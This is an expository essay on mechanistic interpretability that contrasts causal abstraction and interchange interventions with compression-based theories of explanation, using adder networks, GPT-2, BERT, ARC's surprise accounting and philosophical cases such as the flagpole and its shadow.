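# Causal abstraction and the difference between explaining a neural network and compressing it

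## What separates explaining a neural network from shortening it

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description and a simple description of the same system. It holds when changing a part of the simple description has the same effect as changing the matching part of the detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained neural networks run, use this relation to test proposed explanations. They need a test because a neural network computes with a long list of numbers adjusted by training, and reading the list explains very little. Another idea, from information theory and the philosophy of science, is that explaining something means compressing its description into a shorter one from which a reader can recover the original. The two ideas often support the same explanations, but they support different ones in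 cases as simple as addition.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrated the causal test with a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Suppose the network never makes a mistake. Here are four descriptions of it:

- a compressed file of its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), from which a computer can rebuild the network exactly;
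- the sentence "it outputs the sum";
- a program that adds x and y, then adds z to the result;
- a program that adds y and z, then adds x to the result.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A zip file of its weights preserves them exactly, but nobody learns anything by looking at it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that zip files in general need not bring more understanding than the originals. The sentence "the network adds its three inputs" is true and very short, but it leaves open how the network gets to the sum. The programs (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) each describe a way of getting there. They are equally short and give the same output for every input, but the first computes x + y partway through, while the second computes y + z. Neither the network's inputs and outputs nor the lengths of the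 programs can therefore show which program the network follows.

The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both produce a much shorter book, but only Kepler's contains anything new about the planets.

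### What length measures

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 a million times has a short description because a one-line rule regenerates it, while a random string of the same length has no short description. Compression is lossless if the short description reproduces the original exactly, and lossy if it reproduces something close.

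The answer depends partly on the language. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, description lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other, whatever is being described. Wilkenfeld, who defends the compression view in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), therefore says the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. The adder's data are not rich enough. Its two programs are a line each, so a translator could easily be longer than both together. The programs are the same length because swapping the names x and z turns one into the other. A language with a special symbol for "the first two inputs" would make one of them shorter, but the difference would be due to the language rather than the network.

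It also matters whether a description is of the network's behaviour or of its weights. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) further trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, until it summed three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which take up some four billion bits at 32 bits each. The task has only 1,000 possible inputs, each with an answer between 3 and 30, so a table of its behaviour fits in 5,000 bits. "It outputs the sum" takes 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits a character, and is enough to reconstruct the whole table. The sentence is therefore a lossless compression of the behaviour, but it is worthless as a compression of the weights, because endlessly many settings of the weights would produce the same table.

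A short description of a network's weights indirectly gives its behaviour, because anyone who can rebuild the weights can run the network. But it may not be a usable account of that behaviour. If an engineer fills a network with the output of a random-number generator started from the seed 7, one line of text is enough to recover every weight, but nobody can tell from that line what the network will output without running it.

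The two programs for the adder describe the steps from input to output, a level between the network's weights and its behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, place the aim of mechanistic interpretability at this level. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a behavioural description, which summarises how outputs relate to inputs, from a mechanistic one, which is meant to identify the intermediate variables that produce that relation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs agree with the network's, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps do. Both programs certainly have behavioural faithfulness, but finding out whether either has explanatory faithfulness requires changing something inside the network.

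### Swapping a value between inputs

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The program that starts with x and y becomes a causal model with three input variables and two rules:

S = x + y

output = S + z

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Setting S to 20 makes the output 20 + z, whatever x and y are.

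In an interchange intervention, the model runs on a base input, but one variable is set to the value it has on a second input, called the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). S is 1 + 2 = 3 on the base and 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Setting S to 9 on the base and adding the base's third number, 3, gives an output of 12. Without the swap, the model outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source.

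The prediction of 12 makes the program testable. A researcher who suspects that some part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers can run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record that part's contents, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and replace that part's contents with the recorded ones. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

This test is weak because the rival program gives the same output. Under that program, the swapped variable would be the sum of the last two numbers, which is 11 on the source, and the output would again be 1 + 11 = 12. The two programs agree whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which does separate the programs. The output is 9 + 5 = 14 if the network adds the first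 two numbers first, and 1 + 11 = 12 if it adds the last two first. If all the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, about one pair of inputs in fifteen fails to separate the programs, so researchers run the test on many pairs.

### Where in the network to make the swap

In a causal model the variable S has a name. In a network somebody has to find it. A network computes in layers: each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies some simple non-linear function as well. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A hand-made adder with a single inner layer, two activations and no non-linear function is enough to show the difficulty:

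h₁ = 0.6x + 0.6y − 0.8z

h₂ = 0.8x + 0.8y + 0.6z

output = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

These eight weights add three numbers exactly. On (1, 2, 3) the activations are −0.6 and 4.2, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6) they are 0.6 and 10.8, and the output is 15. In the interchange intervention, swapping h₁ alone gives 5.76, and swapping h₂ alone gives 15.24. Neither is near 12, so these swaps alone suggest that the network has no variable for x + y.

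That would be a mistake, because the variable is there but is spread across both activations. The activations h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the layer's activation space. Each direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the activations. The sum 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals x + y exactly, and the sum for the perpendicular direction, −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, equals z. Rotating the axes to lie along these two directions changes the coordinates but loses no information and preserves every distance and angle. In the new coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3). Rotating the axes back gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 9, and the network outputs 12.

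Like this adder, trained networks often mix several quantities across the same activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, notes that a layer's individual activations often have no readable meaning, so its method learns which directions to swap. Pîslar and colleagues also learned which directions to swap in GPT-2 small, whose layers have 768 activations for each piece of the input text.

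### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested interchange interventions for which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. If every base is also its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out. With different sources, the two scores can be far apart. Suppose a network correctly adds x, y and z and stores y + z at some location, but the hypothesis being tested is that this location holds x + y. The network's ordinary accuracy is 100%, but its IIA is 6.7% over all pairs of inputs with numbers from 1 to 10, because the swap succeeds only on pairs for which both programs give the same output.

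The result was less clear for GPT-2 small. Pîslar and colleagues tested all the rival orders of addition at each of the model's twelve layers. They could find x, y and z separately up to layer 4, which means the model had not added anything yet. At layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, adding x and y first matched the model better than the other orders did, but only partially. Perhaps it matched better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

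One model did score perfectly at every layer. It was the causal version of "it outputs the sum", with a single inner variable that holds x + y + z and passes it on. A perfect score is easy to get with this model. If a researcher swaps a part of the network that carries everything the output depends on, the network gives the answer for the source input, as the model predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it leaves the network as much of a black box as before. A high IIA therefore has to be read together with how much the model specifies about the network's inner workings.

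### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how much a short description and a causal match each contribute to an explanation. Wilkenfeld holds that good compression is enough if people can use it to regenerate what they need to know. Researchers in the programme that grew out of the three-number test hold that a short description alone lacks the causal match an explanation needs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that a causal match is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information, because under fairly weak conditions some mapping will match any network to any algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a causal match is enough to say that a network implements an algorithm, but think a good explanation should also predict what the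 network will do in new circumstances.

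## The view that a good enough compression is an explanation

Wilkenfeld imagines students who have crammed for an exam and memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he, their teacher, does not know by heart. He can still produce it, because he remembers some basic facts and rules and knows roughly how such proofs go. In his view, understanding logic means having a small stored kernel and being able to rebuild the rest from it.

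By his definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. The context determines what is useful. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help in an exam. The person must also have some idea of which information matters. Otherwise, someone who listed facts at random could count as understanding better than someone who gave the few relevant ones.

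A friend of Wilkenfeld's at graduate school memorised a whole proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been stuck, whereas a seasoned logician could have worked it out. Wilkenfeld uses the logician's ability to produce more from less against critics who say that understanding is just useful knowledge. Someone who can get a single new result from a theory surely understands it less than someone who can get whole new proofs from it. If so, the ratio of what people can produce to what they store matters, and that ratio measures compression.

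The definition does not mention causes. Wilkenfeld accepts that causal knowledge usually compresses well, since a claim that one sort of thing causes another covers many cases at once. But people understand mathematics, and nothing causes a mathematical truth. He also thinks that people can understand an event through its effects. He could not remember who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was, but he knew that the assassination had started the First World War, so he inferred that the victim was important and the killers were foreign. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, instead defines understanding as an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, regardless of the model's length.

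Wilkenfeld writes about understanding, which is a state of a person, while an explanation is something one person can give to another. Queloz and Beckmann connect the two by treating an explanation as an attempt to pass on a model. The explanation succeeds if the listener can then use the model to predict what they could not predict before. On this view, a good explanation of a neural network is a short description from which people can work out what they need to know about it.

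### Deriving much from a few patterns

Philosophers of science had a similar idea decades earlier. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of separate assumptions people have to accept. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, argued that it explains by reducing the number of argument patterns instead. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling them. One such pattern includes the line "Organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P", where A and P are blanks. With different variants and traits filled in, the same pattern can explain sickle cell anaemia and other inherited conditions.

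Kitcher scores whole sets of derivations rather than single ones. A set scores higher if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and has patterns that put tighter limits on what may fill their blanks. A derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the best set. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, and the result follows from this, but the spell explains nothing. Kitcher's reason is that a set of derivations based on spells would either leave out ordinary salt or also need the usual chemical pattern, which already covers salt under a spell.

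The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes Kitcher's idea of unification as essentially "descriptive economy or information compression". Wilkenfeld agrees that Kitcher's central insight is the same as his own, but he allows the stored kernel to be any representation, including part of a causal story, whereas Kitcher requires an argument. Wilkenfeld also counts only what a person can unpack.

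Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording applied the idea of compactness to neural networks in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their properties after training. But the code alone is not a compression of the trained weights, because rebuilding them exactly would also require the training data and the random numbers from which training started. Someone who had all of these would know how the network got its weights, which is different from knowing the steps it takes to recognise a dog.

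### Why prediction shortens descriptions

Queloz and Beckmann's account, from September 2026, ties compression to prediction. They divide a description of some data into two parts: a model, M, and whatever is still needed to recover the data, D, once the model is known. If L stands for length in bits, the model compresses the data when

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

One of their examples is an hourly report on whether it is raining, which takes one bit an hour, or 24 bits a day. Suppose an observer discovers that a cold front brings exactly one unbroken six-hour band of rain every day. The band can start at 19 different hours, so five bits are enough to record the start, and the rest of the day's reports can be worked out from it. If the rule takes 200 bits to write down, then after ten days the rule and the starting times take 250 bits, against 240 for the hourly reports. From the eleventh day on,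 the rule and the starting times take fewer bits than the hourly reports.

The same arithmetic works when a model gives only probabilities. An event to which the model gives probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits to record. An event with probability 1 takes no bits, a fair coin toss takes one, and an event with probability 3/4 takes about 0.415. A model that predicts better leaves fewer bits to record.

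A model can also fit past data by memorising accidental details that don't help with future data. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that people want a short description of future data. Their formula adds the model's length to the length of that description, and weights the model's length by how much simplicity matters in the case at hand. A physicist looking for a single law might set the weight high, and an ethnographer studying one culture might set it low. The formula also rewards models that cover more phenomena. Kepler's laws shorten a table of planetary positions but not tables of comets or tides, whereas Newton's laws shorten all three.

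Queloz and Beckmann nevertheless reject Wilkenfeld's claim that understanding is compression. They think understanding consists of a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject are related. People with such a model can predict things, and they do not need to store what they can predict. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, or in their words its "representational shadow".

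They also point out that good predictions can come from a model too big for anyone to follow. They call this opaque understanding and count many deep learning systems as examples. People value short principles partly because experts have to show others their competence and teachers have to pass on their knowledge. A neural network is under no such pressure, so it can be an excellent compression of its training data and still be of no use as an explanation of itself.

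### Scoring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, has turned this arithmetic into a score for explanations of networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

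The first term counts the facts that the explanation assumes without further reason, at one bit for each yes-or-no fact. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total is better.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. A version with four inputs fits on three lines:

top = (a AND NOT b) OR (c AND d)

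bottom = (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT c OR NOT d)

output = top OR bottom

Each input is TRUE or FALSE, so there are 16 possible combinations, and the output is TRUE for all of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 16 coin tosses all coming up heads, which is 16 bits of surprise.

A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR. This fact takes one bit to state, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 16 × 0.415 = 6.64 bits of surprise, for a total of 7.64 bits.

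The full explanation is that the bottom half is the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other, and every input that has a NOT in one half has none in the other. This explanation takes 11 bits by ARC's count: one for the last gate, seven for whether the NOTs match at each pair of corresponding connections, and three for the pairs of AND and OR gates. It leaves no surprise to add, so the total is also 11.

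| Explanation | Four inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 16 = 16 bits | 0 + 256 = 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 + 6.64 = 7.64 bits | 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 8 + 4.79 = 12.79 bits | 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND matches an OR | 11 + 0 = 11 bits | 23 + 0 = 23 bits |

With eight inputs, the full explanation scores best by a wide margin. With four, the explanation that cites only the last gate scores best, even though it treats the circuit's behaviour as a coincidence with a 1% chance of happening and the whole circuit guarantees that behaviour. The score depends on how much behaviour there is to explain, and when there is little, an explanation that leaves it to chance can score better than the true one.

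Surprise accounting still requires more than a short description of behaviour. The shortest description of either circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", but this only states what needs explaining. An explanation lowers the total surprise by pointing to facts about the circuit that make the behaviour likely. If a network has memorised a list of facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

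### Short proofs and tight guarantees

Another way to use length is to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof and measure the proof's length. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had one layer and had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

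The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. In a transformer, a step called attention sets how much each input item counts towards the output. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4. So the largest number usually got most of the attention, and the network copied whatever it attended to.

They then devised 102 proof strategies. Each one takes a network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. They also proved that this guarantee holds whatever the weights are. If a proof is based on a wrong idea of how the network works, the guarantee will still be true, but it will probably be too low to be of interest.

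The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. This is enough because, given how attention works, if the network is right on all the simpler sequences built from a sequence's own numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. Even shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about the group.

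| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

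The last column gives an estimate of how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. This number tended to be lower for shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues conclude that writing a short proof requires more understanding of the network, and that the proof also provides some. But shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, because they relied on simplifications that were only roughly true of the networks.

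The last two proofs in the table are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other, so length was not the only thing that mattered. The better proof separates the average effect of one part of the network from its small variations, and needs a worst-case bound only on the variations. This works because the researchers knew which parts barely vary. They found a similar effect across networks. Some proofs treat attention as if it depended on a single direction in the network's activations, and the closer this was to the truth for a given network, the better the guarantee, even between proofs of the same length. This is good evidence that describing the inside of a network accurately matters separately from brevity. Brevity is not enough by itself, since the shortest proof of all guarantees only that the network is right at least 0% of the time.

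Some facts about a network may have no short proof. The table that determines attention in these networks is the product of four smaller tables, each of which is close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced all four with their simple patterns and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless. The actual error was orders of magnitude smaller than the worst case. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors like these don't accumulate. They also acknowledge that their networks were toy models and that they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs.

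ARC, which funded the work, concluded that proofs would not scale to large networks. It prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume that there is no hidden structure until someone points it out. For example, someone who knows of no pattern in the digits of π would naturally guess that a tenth of them are zeros, though nobody has proved it. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that pick the largest number, and his estimates came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs had. But unlike a proof, an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure.

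Both lines of work have continued. ARC describes its current research as theoretical work on producing formal mechanistic explanations of what networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites further studies on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and presents these proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it.

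### The zip file

One objection is that a zip file is a compression but explains nothing. Wilkenfeld answers that his definition concerns what people can do. He considers someone who notices a run of similar symbols in a proof, makes up a quick rule for those, and memorises the rest. That might be a fine way for a computer to store the proof, but hardly anyone could rebuild a proof that way, so it does not count as understanding. This answer works for zip files, but it makes human ability part of the definition, so we can no longer tell from a description's length alone whether it explains.

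Queloz and Beckmann answer that even a zip program picks up on some structure. It shortens a file by finding repetitions and giving common symbols shorter codes, which amounts to a modest kind of prediction about what comes next. They cite an experiment in which Delétang and colleagues used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data. The results were noisy because the program had picked up only shallow patterns. Similarly, the stenographer's shorthand would shorten other texts in the same notation as Brahe's catalogue, but nobody could use it to predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression alone "underdetermines what is understood", since people can shorten the same data using very different structures.

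They reject the rule that a compression is an explanation if it captures the subject itself rather than the notation, because the same compression can be enlightening for one purpose and a nuisance for another. Their example comes from logic. Logicians normally use several connecting words, such as "and", "or" and "not", but Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single symbol meaning "not both", the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. This makes everyday reasoning harder, since "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B) and longer statements soon become unreadable. But for someone who studies logic itself, it is a real discovery that one symbol is enough.

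This is a good reply to the claim that compression has nothing to do with understanding. It is less helpful for choosing between explanations of a network, because you still have to decide which structure you care about. For the network that adds three numbers, neither a zip file of the weights nor the sentence "it outputs the sum" captures the steps between input and output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations are compressions, but only "compressions of a particular kind", those that help people understand. They say a mechanistic explanation of a neural network must describe real parts of the network, trace the causes from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. They judge its explanatory faithfulness by comparing it with the network's activations at each layer, regardless of how long the explanation is.

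### The flagpole and its shadow

With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. Anyone who knows the height and the angle of the sun can work out the length of the shadow, and anyone who knows the shadow and the angle can work out the height:

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle)

height = shadow × tan(angle)

The two calculations are equally short and use the same facts about light. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, while the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Kitcher credits the problem to Sylvain Bromberger, who raised it in the 1960s against the theory that explaining something means deriving it from laws of nature. It is equally a problem for anyone who judges explanations by their length.

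Kitcher replies by looking beyond the two calculations. People explain the sizes of things as different as windows, mountains and stars by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. A flagpole is 10 metres tall because somebody designed it that way and its height hasn't changed since. If scientists added a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows, they would have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If they used the shadow pattern instead of the usual one, they would lose conclusions, because an object in the dark has no shadow.

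He then considers a cleverer opponent, who says that an object in the dark would cast a shadow if lit, a sheet of clear glass would if painted, and an embryo's gut would if unrolled and lit. The opponent might stretch this idea to cover every object whose size science can explain. But the pattern would then depend on a property like "would cast a shadow if lit, or if painted, or if unrolled and lit, and so on". Kitcher says this is many patterns under one name. He allows only properties that people can sensibly generalise from, and this one does not qualify.

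As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply relies on the accident that some objects cast no shadow. In a world where everything cast enough shadows to reveal its size, shadows still would not explain sizes. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), argues that no theory like Kitcher's can solve the problem. The encyclopedia illustrates his argument with the solar system. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so an astronomer can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, and there are as many of one as of the other. Yet people ordinarily think that only the first explains anything. A defender of unification could say that the two are equally good explanations in basic physics, but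 Kitcher cannot, because he wants to recover ordinary judgements about causes from unification. Mulnix has defended Friedman's version of the theory against Barnes.

Kitcher's reply also requires that a derivation outside the best set explain nothing, because otherwise the shadow's length would still explain the flagpole's height a little. But it would be odd to say that Galileo's law of falling bodies explains nothing just because Newton's theory unifies more.

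The flagpole problem carries over to neural networks. If a network adds x and y to get S and then adds z, its output is S + z. The equation S = output − z is equally true and no longer than the first. A follower of Kitcher could reply that you can always work forwards from a network's input but usually can't work backwards from its output, because networks tend to lose information along the way. For example, you can't tell from an output of 6 which three numbers went in. But some networks lose no information from one layer to the next, so their early activations can be calculated from their late ones as well as the other way round, as with Barnes's planets.

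Wilkenfeld is instead willing to grant that every explanation of why an event happened has to mention its causes, because that may be what people mean by "why". He would still keep compression as his account of understanding in general, including in subjects such as mathematics, where there are no causes. That concession is a large one for neural networks, since researchers who ask how a network arrives at an answer want to know what inside it caused that answer.

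## The view that an explanation must match the network's causes

Lengthening the flagpole from 10 metres to 12 lengthens its shadow from 17.3 metres to 20.8. Standing a board in the shadow's path shortens the shadow but doesn't change the pole's height. Two equations link height and shadow, but only the one that gives the shadow's length from the pole's height still holds after someone changes its input.

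The philosopher James Woodward based an account of explanation on this difference. Woodward (1997) calls a relationship invariant if it stays the same while various other things change, and he distinguishes such relationships from laws of nature. The rule for this pole isn't a law of nature, because it fails on a cloudy day. But it holds for a wide range of heights, so we can use it to work out what would happen if the pole were taller. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a version of this account, which is usually called interventionism. On their version, people explain an outcome by finding what makes a difference to it. With a good explanation, people can work out what would have happened if things had been different, and they gain some control over the outcome, at least in principle.

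On this view, an explanation's length doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* point out that even a claim about a single event can explain something if it answers a what-if question. Such a claim hardly compresses anything. The view also distinguishes the adder's two equations, output = S + z and S = output − z. Overwriting S changes the output as the first equation predicts, but overwriting the output leaves S unchanged, so the second equation is false.

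By this standard, a neural network's weights are already an excellent explanation. Anyone with a computer can change any activation and calculate exactly what follows. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept that researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a network in this sense, but nobody can understand them. The researchers therefore want a model that is simple enough to understand and still correctly predicts the effects of such changes, and they need to define when a model does this.

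### When two models describe the same system

Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results. In some, patients whose total went up had more heart disease, and in others they had less. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use this history to show how a simplified model can go wrong. Blood contains both LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. If one diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL, both raise the total by 20 but have opposite effects on the heart. A model that contains only the total represents both diets as the same intervention, "raise the total by 20", so its prediction will be wrong for one of them.

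Rubenstein and colleagues defined a relation between models that excludes such conflicts. The detailed model is the low-level model, and the simplified one is the high-level model. One translation, written τ, turns each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. Another, written ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

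τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as two calculations that must give the same result. Their example is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, while the high-level model has only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. Suppose the groups would cast 10, 15 and 20 yes votes without advertising, and an advertisement raises the first number to 18. An analyst can run the advertisement in the low-level model and count the 99 separate votes by group, which gives 18, 15 and 20, so yes wins by 53 to 46. The analyst can also run the advertisement in the high-level model, which gives the same totals and winner directly. If the two calculations agree for every choice of advertisements, an analyst can study the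 effects of advertising without the 99 separate votes.

Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their definition for probabilistic models, so the two routes must give the same probabilities. They also put two conditions on ω. First, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that it corresponds to something a person could do to the system. Second, if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

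They proved that some common simplifications meet the definition. For example, a scientist can replace a set of causes and a set of effects with their averages if the effects are weighted sums of the causes and every cause has the same total influence on the effects, because then it doesn't matter which cause went up. Cholesterol fails this condition because the influences of LDL and HDL have opposite signs.

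### Giving each variable its own part

Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformation is too permissive, because it can hold between a model with a causal link and a model without one. Their example uses two unnamed variables, called a switch and a lamp here. In the first model the lamp copies the switch, and in the second neither affects the other. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the switch, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both switch and lamp to the same position. If ω translates "turn the switch on" as "turn both on", matching interventions always give matching results, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

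The problem comes from choosing ω separately from τ. In this example τ leaves every state unchanged, so "turn the switch on" should translate to itself, and the lamp in the second model would not respond. Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed that τ should determine ω. They also required every high-level state to come from some low-level state, because otherwise the high-level model could contain possibilities that the low-level model lacks.

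The strictest of their definitions is constructive abstraction, which later work on neural networks adopted. In the form that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, it works like this:

- Each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables. No two groups overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group.
- For each high-level variable, a map reads its value from its own group and from nothing else.
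- These maps together determine τ and ω, and the result must be an exact transformation.

The election model passes because each group's total depends only on that group's 33 votes, and an analyst can set a total by setting all 33. Setting a single vote has no high-level counterpart because it does not determine the group's total.

According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, every simplification of this kind consists of three operations. The researcher drops some variables, merges others into groups, and then merges values that make no difference. The last operation can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it did so because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet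 one too. A model with the values "red" and "not red" makes it clearer which changes of color would have changed the bird's behavior than one that lists every shade.

### From experiments on BERT to a definition

Researchers began swapping activations between inputs before they tied the practice to this theory. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but if both sentences contain "not", the second implies the first. A short algorithm gets every pair right. It works out how the two nouns are related, stores the result in a variable, and reverses it if the sentences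 contain "not".

After ordinary training for this kind of task, BERT scored 94% on the pairs without "not" and 2% on the pairs with it, apparently because it ignored the word. After further training on pairs with "not", it scored 90% on such pairs, even though the test pairs contained nouns that this training had left out. Geiger, Richardson and Potts considered this weak evidence that BERT had learned the algorithm, because it concerned only inputs and outputs.

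They next trained probes, small models that predict some quantity from a network's activations. The probes could predict the relation between the nouns from the activations at 34 of the 36 places tested. This did not show whether or where BERT used the relation, because a probe detects only a correlation.

Finally, they ran about seven million interchange interventions at one promising place, one for every ordered pair of examples. If BERT stored the relation there, a swap between two examples with different relations should reverse its answer, and a swap between examples with the same relation should change nothing. They found a set of 98 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and smaller sets of 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. The match was therefore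 not due to chance, but the largest set contained less than 4% of the examples. They had tested only one place thoroughly and had not searched for the largest possible set, so BERT may have followed the algorithm on more examples than this. They acknowledged that their method was "not yet formally grounded".

A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues grounded it in constructive abstraction. In their adder, the variable S only takes values that some input produces, so a researcher who tries every input as a source has tried every possible value of S. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair of base and source, and also passes the corresponding test for the variable that holds z, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network.

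Geiger, Lu and colleagues argued that a match of this kind tells researchers both what a part of the network encodes and what the network does with it. The part that holds x + y might also correlate with z, so a probe would find z there, but swaps would show that the network doesn't use that part's information about z. Attribution methods score each part by how much it contributes to the output. These scores are causal, but a single number cannot show that one part holds x + y and that the network then adds z to it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested two networks on a harder set of sentence pairs. A model based on BERT got 88% right and partly matched a causal model of the task, whereas a simpler network got 46% right and did not match it.

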